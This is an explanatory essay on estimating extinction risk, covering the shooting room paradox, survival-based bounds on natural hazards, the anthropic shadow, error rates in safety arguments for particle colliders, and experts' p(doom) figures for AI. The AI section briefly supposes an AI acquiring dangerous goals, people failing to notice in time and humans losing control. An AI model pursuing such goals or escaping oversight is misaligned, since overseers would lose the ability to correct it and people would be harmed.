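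In a 1996 mailing-list discussion, Hal Finney suggested that people in the shooting room pair off and bet at even odds, with one person in each pair betting on a double six. By the end, 90% of the people betting on a double six would have won. *RE: Shooting room paradox* (CurtAdams, 1996) replied that this was a variant of an old gambler's fallacy, doubling the stake after every loss. A gambler with unlimited money would almost surely win eventually, but every bet could still be a bad one.

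The economist Hanson (1996), in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, called the case an explicit counterexample to the Doomsday Argument, because someone who knows the odds has no reason to be alarmed by the proportion who die. Hanson reports that Leslie accepted this but replied that we are not in that position. We don't know the hazard rate for humanity, so our birth rank might still be evidence about it. The shooting room doesn't settle whether it is, but it does show that we can't equate our own risk with the probability that humanity will eventually end, or with the proportion of people who will be alive when it does.

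The calculation for the capped game also works when the hazard varies between groups. If group $n$ faces a hazard of $h_n$, expected deaths divided by expected entrants is the average hazard, weighted by the expected number of people who face each one. A cap isn't necessary if the expected number of people is finite. With a constant hazard, that number is infinite only if the population grows fast enough forever to offset the falling chance of survival. A population confined to one planet could not keep growing that fast. Even if people spread through space at nearly the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow no faster than the cube of time, while their chance of surviving a constant hazard would fall exponentially. The expected number of people would therefore be finite if there were a limit to how densely they could live.

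## What humanity's survival so far shows about the risk

Our history seems to support a more cheerful forecast than the Doomsday Argument's gloomy one, which is based on our place in the order of births. People have lived through ice ages, volcanic eruptions, plagues and the Cold War, and every prediction of the end of the world has so far been wrong. This record can make the risk of extinction seem close to zero.

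### A bound from the age of our species

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far to estimate how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be. It assumes that these causes pose a constant hazard $\mu$ per year, which fits the fossil record of many kinds of animal fairly well. The probability of surviving $t$ years is then $e^{-\mu t}$. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the hazard had been 1 in 10,000 per year, their chance of lasting that long would have been only about one in 500 million.

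This method covers every natural hazard at once, including those nobody has thought of, so it doesn't assume that the list of known causes is complete.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors find a bound by comparing each hazard with a very low one, 1 in 100 million per year, under which survival was almost guaranteed. The next table gives the yearly hazards that would have made survival ten times or a million times less probable than it was under this low hazard.

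| Length of the record | Ten times less probable | A million times less probable |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (a fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for natural risks, 1 in 870,000 per year, comes from the last row. That is a risk of about 0.01% per century, compared with about 0.7% for 1 in 14,000 per year.

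These bounds are likelihood ratios, so what a person should believe also depends on her prior. Suppose she is 99% confident that the hazard is 1 in 87,000 and 1% confident that it is 1 in 100 million. After accounting for 200,000 years of survival, she should still be 91% confident in the higher hazard. If she had started with 99% confidence in a hazard of 1 in 14,000 instead, her confidence in it should have fallen to about 0.01%.

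Other evidence fits the bounds from the 200,000-year record. The highest estimate of the mammalian extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 per species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

### New dangers and tiny ones

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined since our species began. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that the technology of the past century made nuclear weapons possible and that further breakthroughs may lead to worse weapons. Our ancestors' survival is no evidence about the danger from either. When the same method is applied to the 81 years since 1945, a constant risk of 2.8% per year gives a 10% chance of surviving that long, so our survival is weaker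 evidence against lower risks.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors think that human activity now poses more risk than nature does. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the lower of those odds gives a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious bound on the natural risk. Some dangers are partly natural, such as a new disease that spreads by air travel. Anyone who claims that such a disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wiping us out must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

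If the hazard varies over time, the method bounds only its average. The probability of survival falls to 10% once the yearly hazards add up to about 2.3. A hazard of almost zero until 1945 and 1% per year since then adds up to only 0.8. Our survival so far is therefore compatible with a present risk of 1% per year, which, if it continued, would make extinction by 2100 slightly more likely than not.

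A record of survival also cannot bring the upper bound on the hazard down to zero. A hazard of one in a billion per year would have given humanity a 99.98% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so survival is only 1.0002 times as probable if the hazard is exactly zero. A longer record would exclude smaller hazards, but any finite record is almost no evidence against a small enough positive hazard.

### The anthropic shadow

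Observers always find that their own species has survived, however dangerous the universe is. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) calculated how badly this might mislead them about the danger. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed the idea and named it after the part of history that nobody could have survived to observe.

Suppose a catastrophe had probability $P$ of happening in some past period, and would have killed everyone with probability $Q$. (Their own $Q$ is the probability of surviving it, which is $1-Q$ in this notation.)

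1. There are survivors if the catastrophe didn't happen, which has probability $1-P$, or if it happened and spared some people, which has probability $P(1-Q)$. These add up to $1-PQ$.
2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it happened, given that there are survivors, is

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{survivors}) = \frac{P(1-Q)}{1-PQ}$$

3. The true probability $P$ is larger than this by a factor of

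$$\frac{1-PQ}{1-Q}$$

Suppose $P = 0.1$ and $Q = 0.9$, and imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. The catastrophe strikes 100 of them and leaves survivors on ten. There are then 910 planets with people on them, and only ten of those, or 1.1%, have a catastrophe in their past. If the people on these planets took that proportion as the risk, they would underestimate the true risk of 10% by a factor of 9.1.

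As $Q$ approaches one, the factor grows without limit. If the catastrophe always kills everyone, anyone still alive will find none in their past, whatever $P$ is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in probability estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe us out.

They think the problem affects hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. We could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth within the last million years, because the impact would have prevented us from existing. But astronomers can look for asteroids with telescopes and count exploding stars in other galaxies, and this evidence doesn't depend on the Earth having escaped such disasters.

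### The date of the Earth's formation

If empty space is not in its most stable state, it could undergo vacuum decay, in which a bubble of a more stable state forms somewhere and expands at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Because the bubble would travel as fast as light, no telescope could show it destroying anything else before it reached us.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, used the date of the Earth's formation as another source of evidence. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. For example, if the average wait for decay were a billion years, a region would be 60 times more likely to survive the first 5 billion years after the Big Bang than the first 9.1 billion, which is about when the Earth formed.

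To turn this into a bound, they multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time by the probability that a region had survived until then. The time that observers need to evolve makes no difference, because it reduces the probability by the same factor for every formation date. If the average wait is less than 2.5 billion years, an observer has less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as ours. If it is less than 1.1 billion years, the chance is below 0.1%. They therefore concluded with 99.9% confidence that the rate is at most about one per billion years.

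Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that this argument doesn't work for most catastrophes. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so if the hazard is constant once a planet has formed, a late-forming planet is as likely to survive its first 4.6 billion years as an early-forming one. The formation date is therefore no evidence about the hazard. The argument works only for something like vacuum decay, which would also have prevented the planet from forming.

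In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay. For disasters that turn planets into black holes or exotic matter, they point out that the other planets in the solar system are still there.

They also argue that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as particle accelerators do, so the risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion per year. Kent replies that the study they rely on supports a factor of only ten under sufficiently cautious assumptions.

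### Survival as evidence of safety

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivors can take their record at face value. The formula correctly gives the number of catastrophes they should expect to find if they already know $P$. But to infer $P$ from the record, they must also count their survival as evidence.

Suppose a supervolcano on some planet had the same chance of erupting in each of the past 100 periods, and each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. The survivors find traces of exactly one eruption and wonder whether the chance of an eruption per period is 10% or 1%.

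| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 10% | Probability if the chance is 1% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody survives all 100 periods | 0.008% | 40% | about 5,000 to one for 1% |
| One eruption, given survival | 37% | 9% | about four to one for 10% |
| Both together | 0.003% | 3.7% | about 1,250 to one for 1% |

The second row contains the anthropic shadow, because for survivors, finding even one eruption is evidence that eruptions are common. But surviving at all is much stronger evidence that they are rare. The combined ratio is exactly what the survivors would get from seeing one head in 100 tosses of a coin when no lives depended on the result.

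Thomas explains why with the example of a man who tosses a coin while his dog watches. Whenever the coin lands heads, the dog has a known chance of barking. If the dog never barks, its silence gives the man no reason to adjust his estimate of the coin's bias, because once he knows the number of heads, the bias doesn't affect the chance of barking. Similarly, once we know how many eruptions there were, the probability that people survived them all depends on $Q$ and not on $P$.

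The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same implication. For $N$ periods and $k$ catastrophes, the probability of the record and of there being anyone to read it is proportional to

$$P^k(1-P)^{N-k}(1-Q)^k$$

For any $Q$ below one, this is largest when $P = k/N$, the frequency the survivors observe. With a clean record, it reduces to $(1-P)^N$, which is largest at $P = 0$ even if every catastrophe kills everyone. So on this model a clean record *is* evidence of a low risk.

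Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors had tried to correct their bound for the same supposed bias. They considered that our ancestors might have needed a long time to become able to study their own past, and they assumed that someone did become able to. If the ability arises by chance at a constant rate, the correction raises the bound from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000. The change is small because a species facing a high hazard would reach that stage only if it did so unusually quickly, and would then find that its history was short.

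The correction is large only if the ability takes a nearly fixed time to develop. They find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

Thomas thinks no correction is necessary. We know both that humanity has survived for $t$ years and that it can now study its past. The probability of both is

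$$e^{-\mu t} \times P(\text{able to study its past by now} \mid \text{survived until now})$$

The second factor doesn't depend on $\mu$, so the original bounds still hold. He applies the same reasoning to vacuum decay. The universe around us has lasted 13.7 billion years, which had less than a 5% chance if the average wait is below about 4.5 billion years. This bound is stronger than the 2.5 billion years that Tegmark and Bostrom obtained at the same confidence level.

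### How your existence counts

Survival is not always evidence of safety. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because he chose them for having lived so long. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. Burock (2025) argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that selection problems of this kind have nothing special to do with observers.

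Whether our planet's survival so far is evidence that the risk is low depends on how you treat your own existence. Suppose that under a safe hypothesis, every planet like ours survives long enough for observers to evolve, and under a deadly one, only one in 100 does. If there is only one such planet, the deadly hypothesis implies a 99% chance that nobody would ever exist. Your existence then favours the safe hypothesis by 100 to one, unless you assume that you were bound to exist.

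If there are a vast number of such planets, observers exist whichever hypothesis is true. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence still favours the safe hypothesis by 100 to one, because it has 100 times as many observers. But if you use the self-sampling assumption (SSA) alone and count only those observers, all of them live on planets that survived under either hypothesis, so your planet's survival is no evidence for either.

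Thomas argues against this by imagining Jill, a Martian whose own planet faces no risk of extinction. When she learns about the Earth's history, she should clearly take its survival as evidence of safety. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything she knows. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's estimate of the risk from volcanoes.

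Someone who uses SSA can agree with Thomas about Jill if the reference class is wide enough. Suppose each planet like Earth has a neighbour like Mars with the same number of observers, and the neighbour always survives. Half of all observers live on planets like Earth if the safe hypothesis is true, but only about 1% do if the deadly one is true. Finding yourself on such a planet favours the safe hypothesis by about 50 to one.

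The Cold War is a simpler case, because billions of people had already lived before it. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* replies to the argument that we could only have been born in a world that survived, so our survival is no evidence about the danger. Suppose that on one hypothesis humanity had a 99% chance of destroying itself in the 1960s, and on another it had none. If ours is the only inhabited planet and the reference class includes everyone who ever lives, survival favours the second hypothesis by 100 to one under SSA, just as under SIA.

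Even if the anthropic shadow is real, natural risks may still be low. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the idea but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, leaving at least millions of years. He worries more that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action could set it off. The bounds on risk from our survival can't rule this out, because they apply only if people are not adding to the danger.

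Whichever side of these disputes is right, survival refutes any hypothesis that gave extinction by now a probability of exactly one. But suppose a hypothesis gave it a probability of 99.9999%. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, it favours a hypothesis of no risk over this one by only a million to one, or 60 decibels, so someone who was confident enough of the danger beforehand could still believe in it. Survival also can't show that the risk is zero, since no finite number of safe years rules out a small positive risk.

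## How far to trust an argument or an expert that comes out near zero or one

Someone who reads that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion still has to decide what credence to give it. The figure holds only if the reasoning behind it is right, and experts make mistakes far more often than once in a billion attempts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the claim that the argument is sound. Then

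$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A risk report provides only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Its readers have to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of the catastrophe if it is. Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, and readers put each of the other two chances at one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so their credence in the catastrophe should be just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the report had claimed to prove that the catastrophe was impossible, their credence should still be one in a million.

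The correction matters only near the extremes. If the report had put the probability at 10%, a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw would leave the total between 9.99% and 10.09%.

A flawed report that puts the risk at one in a billion may have overestimated it, but by no more than one in a billion, whereas it may have underestimated the risk by far more. The reverse is true of a report that puts the probability very close to one.

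### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues use several error rates to estimate $P(\text{not } A)$. Journals retract about six in 100,000 papers in a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggests that they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

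None of these rates exactly measures the chance that an argument has a serious flaw. Many flawed papers are never retracted, but rounding errors rarely overturn a conclusion, and physicists may be more careful than the average scientist. Still, one in 1,000 doesn't seem a pessimistic estimate.

An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. If an argument's theory, model and calculations each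 have a 99% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the argument has only a 97% chance of being sound.

### The particle colliders

Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, some people worried that it might produce "strange matter", which could convert the Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis put the probability of this below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Even if the chance of disaster given an error were only one in a million, that would add about three in a billion, which is more than the original estimate.

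They also cite a flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. The safety case relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but observers would always find that their own planet had survived. As the last section explained, Thomas thinks survivors can take their record at face value. If he is right, the correction was the mistake, but either way experts published a flawed argument about whether an accelerator might destroy the Earth.

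For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance that the safety argument is flawed times the chance of disaster if it is, $P(\text{not } A) \times P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, must then be below 1.5 in ten million. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume this without a further argument. Their conclusion depends heavily on a number that they admit nobody knows how to estimate.

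Physicists have quoted far smaller probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the collider's safety, spoke at a conference of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. That is less than the chance of winning a one-in-a-million lottery six times in a row. That figure may be correct if the physics behind it is, but nobody can be sure enough of the physics to justify so small a probability.

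An extreme probability is much easier to trust when several independent arguments support it. Mangano and a colleague, Steven Giddings, gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the collider. Black holes that small should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should also keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes without causing harm, which is good evidence of safety. If they could lose their charge without evaporating, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a million.

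Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The weighted average is about one in ten million, which is 100 times the report's estimate.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The psychiatrist and writer Alexander (2010) describes an election model in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Programmers write bugs and staff mix up candidates' names more often than once in a billion times, so a sensible reader will be much less confident that the incumbent will win. The probability inside the argument is the model's output, and the probability outside it also allows for the model being wrong.

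He also suggests setting $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the probability of X if the argument is worthless, to whatever you would have believed without the argument. Someone who is 99% sure that an argument for safety is sound can therefore let it reduce her probability of disaster by a factor of at most 100. Yet one commenter on LessWrong had used the survival of planets hit by cosmic rays to put the chance of the Large Hadron Collider destroying the world at one in $10^{25}$.

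Extreme probabilities are sometimes fine. If a billion people each hold one lottery ticket, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. You don't need to correct this for the possibility that you've misunderstood how the lottery works, because a mistake is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else. The probability was small from the start, because you divided your credence among a billion alternatives, so no argument had to move it far. This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction by 2100, which isn't one of a billion equally likely alternatives.

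Alexander's worst example is a creationist who calculated that the parts of a living cell had one chance in $10^{4,478,296}$ of coming together at random, and concluded that the odds in favour of a creator were $10^{4,478,296}$ to one. The arithmetic may well have been right, but biologists don't claim that cells formed that way, so the number was irrelevant.

### The Doomsday Argument from outside

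With a 1% prior for Olum's short future of 200 billion people, the Doomsday Argument gives a posterior of 91%. Suppose a woman has only a 20% credence that the argument is sound, and would otherwise keep her prior. Her overall credence in the short future should be

$$0.2 \times 0.91 + 0.8 \times 0.01 \approx 0.19$$

A more populous long future raises the 91% towards 100% but doesn't change the other term, so her overall credence can't exceed $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01$, or about 21%.

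| Credence that the argument is sound | Overall, if the long future has 200 trillion people | Limit for any long future |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 19% | 21% |
| 50% | 46% | 50.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |

The same weighting also moderates the results of exactly zero and one that come from infinite populations. If her prior for an endless human future is 99% and the argument would reduce it to zero, her overall credence falls only to $0.8 \times 0.99$, or about 79%.

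These limits depend on her keeping her credence in the argument fixed at 20%. She might instead treat the rival principles as hypotheses and update her credence in them on her evidence too. Suppose she gives 20% to the self-sampling assumption (SSA) alone and 80% to SSA combined with the self-indication assumption (SIA), which cancels the Doomsday Argument. She has already taken her existence into account and is about to learn her birth rank.

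1. With SIA, she is almost certain of the long future of 200 trillion people, so her chance of having any particular low rank is about one in 198 trillion.
2. With SSA alone, she still gives the short future 1%, and this raises her chance of having that rank to about one in 18 trillion.
3. Her actual rank is therefore about 11 times as probable on SSA alone. Her credence in SSA alone rises from 20% to 73%, and her overall credence in the short future rises to 67%.

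As the long future gets larger, the ratio in the third step grows without limit. Both credences then approach one, and the 21% cap no longer applies.

The result depends on which rival she considers, though. The reviewer in the *London Review of Books* thought that anyone considering the argument today was bound to be alive today. That rival makes her rank practically certain, so updating on her rank would reduce her credence in SSA almost to zero. It is also unclear whether she should update this way at all. SSA and SIA are rules for interpreting evidence, not descriptions of how the world might be, so it is hard to say what it means for one of them to make a birth rank probable. The cap is safe only if her 20% credence in the argument already takes into account everything she knows, including her existence and her rank.

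### Extreme figures for AI

Several well-known people have stated probabilities of doom from AI that are very close to zero or one. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, which a group campaigning for a pause in AI development compiled, warns that people define doom differently and often leave out the horizon. Both problems affect these examples:

- The investor Marc Andreessen's figure is 0%, with no horizon.
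- In 2023, the software engineer Grady Booch compared the probability to that of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. He gave no horizon either.
- In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun put it below 0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) had him calling any guess a wild one, but still considering doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.
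- Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, has given 99.9% for the next 100 years. In March 2024, he wrote on X that he was at 99.999999%, with no horizon. Axios reports 99.99%.

Some researchers have put the probability of doom at one. The commentator Richard Hanania describes a 2022 survey in which experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100%. In another survey, from December 2024, estimates for extinction or extreme disempowerment also went up to 100%. Some of the respondents who answered 100% were probably rounding.

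The differences are easier to see in log odds. LeCun's 0.01% is −40 decibels, and Yampolskiy's three figures are 30, 40 and 80 decibels. The highest and lowest of Yampolskiy's figures differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but moving from one to the other would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100,000. His figures look more like different ways of saying "almost certain" than the results of three calculations.

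Eighty decibels is about 27 bits, where each bit of evidence doubles the odds. To get there from even odds, a person needs evidence that is 100 million times as probable if AI will kill us as if it won't. No single argument could justify that much confidence. If Yampolskiy's reasoning had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and humanity had an even chance of surviving AI if the reasoning was flawed, his probability of doom could be at most 99.95%, or 33 decibels.

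Something else could also kill us first. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of a large asteroid impact is about one in a billion per year. If such an impact would kill everyone, the risk over ten years would account for all of the remaining one in 100 million.

Booch's comparison is much more extreme. A room of 50 cubic metres contains about $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ molecules of oxygen. If each is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the probability that all of them are in the same chosen eighth at a given moment is $(1/8)^{2.6 \times 10^{26}}$, or about −2 × 10²⁷ decibels. He was surely joking, or at least didn't do the calculation, but the comparison illustrates how little we can learn from "practically zero" about what would change someone's mind.

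LeCun's two comparisons from 2024 also differ. An asteroid risk of one in a billion per year is one in ten million per century, 1,000 times lower than 0.01%. He is optimistic partly because he considers a "hard takeoff", in which AI very rapidly becomes far more capable than people, "utterly impossible". *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* replies that such a takeoff seems very unlikely, but that "utterly impossible" is too strong. Even if a hard takeoff is impossible, people could lose control of AI more slowly.

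### Many routes and many steps

The best defence of a figure near one is that AI could kill us in many different ways, and we would have to avoid all of them. If there are $n$ independent routes to extinction and each has probability $p$,

$$P(\text{doom}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Ten independent routes to doom, each with a 50% chance, give a total probability of 99.9%. Justifying a probability of 99.999999% would take 27 such routes, because the chance of avoiding them all is then $1/2^{27}$, or about one in 134 million.

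People who give figures near zero can argue the other way, that a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong. Somebody has to build a sufficiently capable AI, it has to acquire dangerous goals, people have to fail to notice in time, and so on. If there are 14 such steps and each has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of catastrophe is $1/2^{14}$, or 0.006%, which is within LeCun's range.

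Both calculations depend heavily on whether the routes or steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that nobody ever builds an AI that could kill everyone. Without such an AI, none of the 27 routes is possible, so the probability of doom can't exceed 95%, however many more such routes anyone thinks of.

Steps can depend on one another too. Take ten steps with a 50% chance each. If they are independent, the probability of all ten is about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is a careless one in which each step has a 95% chance, and a 90% chance that it is a more careful one in which each has a 45% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall. The probability of all ten is now

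$$0.1 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.9 \times 0.45^{10} \approx 6\%$$

which is about 60 times higher. Someone multiplying the steps together has to raise the probability of each later step to allow for the fact that the earlier ones have happened, and this is easy to forget. A list of steps also describes only one kind of disaster, and extinction could happen in some other way.

So this defence can support fairly confident figures. But to support a figure of 0.99999999, a person must also be almost certain that her list of routes is right and that no common cause could save us. A possible mistake in the argument is itself a common cause, because it affects every route on the list.

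### The spread of expert opinion

Most people who have stated a figure chose one far from zero or one. In a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers who responded, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version asked for the probability of AI causing extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures.

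Hanania reports that the December 2024 survey found a median of 10%, with a quarter of researchers at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* notes that the researchers' 10% can't be converted into a yearly risk because the survey set no date. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

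Individuals' estimates of the probability of doom became front-page news in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction. Three of the estimates in the table come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and Amodei's comes from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Person | Figure | Event | Horizon or condition |
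|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | extinction | not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | extinction | within ten years |

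Williams and Hubinger may disagree less than their figures suggest, since Hubinger stated no condition about regulation. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, gives survival a 60% chance but is explicit that most of it depends on people being able to pause AI, according to the PauseAI list.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean on a similar question. This is probably because people who were already worried were more likely to come. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. These answers are not independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text, including what researchers have written about the risk.

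RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers it covers were most worried about an existential threat. That figure doesn't measure how probable they thought extinction was, because someone who gives it a 10% probability can still worry more about misuse that is already happening.

### Learning from an expert who is certain

Hanania says a layperson can usually trust experts when they agree, but here they can't agree on anything. One response is to average their answers. If 1,000 people answer, one person who says 100% raises the mean by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But if we average log odds instead, a single answer of exactly zero makes the average minus infinity, even if everyone else said 50%. If one person says zero and another says 100%, the average is undefined.

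A listener can also treat an expert's statement as evidence and ask how many times more likely she would be to make it if doom were coming than if it weren't. Intelligent people who know much the same facts have given probabilities from 0% to 100%, so this ratio can't be very large. If it is two, hearing an expert say "99.999999%" should raise the listener's credence from 10% to about 18%. The number of nines hardly matters unless she has a record of being right when she uses that many.

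Experts can also adjust for one another's opinions. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends distinguishing your credence "by my lights" from your credence after accounting for your peers' views. In 2024, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the risk above 50% on his own impression, but at 10–20% after allowing for other people's views. The first figure is more useful to someone collecting opinions, because using the second would count some of the other opinions twice.

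### Whether the figures mean anything

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. They first published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in 2026, saying that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic:

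- She could use past cases. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of many similar drivers. Forecasters have compared extinction from AI to the extinction of animals and to the industrial revolution, but these cases tell us little about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- She could deduce it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, with some help from past impacts, because the system is purely physical. Nobody has such a theory of AI and how people will respond to it.
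- She could offer a subjective judgement. But if Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would rightly ask for their evidence before acting.

They don't object to quantitative forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that makes them. They worry that a number looks like the product of a validated method even when it is a guess, and they think governments owe people a better justification for burdensome restrictions. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in one of the surveys, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

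This criticism weakens the extreme figures most, because if there is no suitable record and no reliable theory, it is hard to see where 80 decibels of evidence could come from. It applies equally to a figure of 0%. A government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is treating an unknown probability as a very small one.

One reason to state figures anyway is that people have to make decisions, and by giving a number they at least show what they believe. Grace told Scientific American that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider extinction a concern. Forecasters can also test part of their method. Harford explains that the Automatic AI Risks Outlook also forecasts smaller disasters, such as AI causing 1,000 deaths. People will be able to check those forecasts, and may learn something about the larger risks, although a good record on small disasters doesn't guarantee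 accuracy about extinction.

Decisions may not require a precise probability. One of Hanania's readers comments that we should respond to a 2% risk of extinction in much the same way as a 17% risk, by trying to reduce it by a few orders of magnitude. A guess that could be wrong by a factor of eight is still useful for that purpose, but it is much less useful for deciding how much freedom or money to give up, which is the decision that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.
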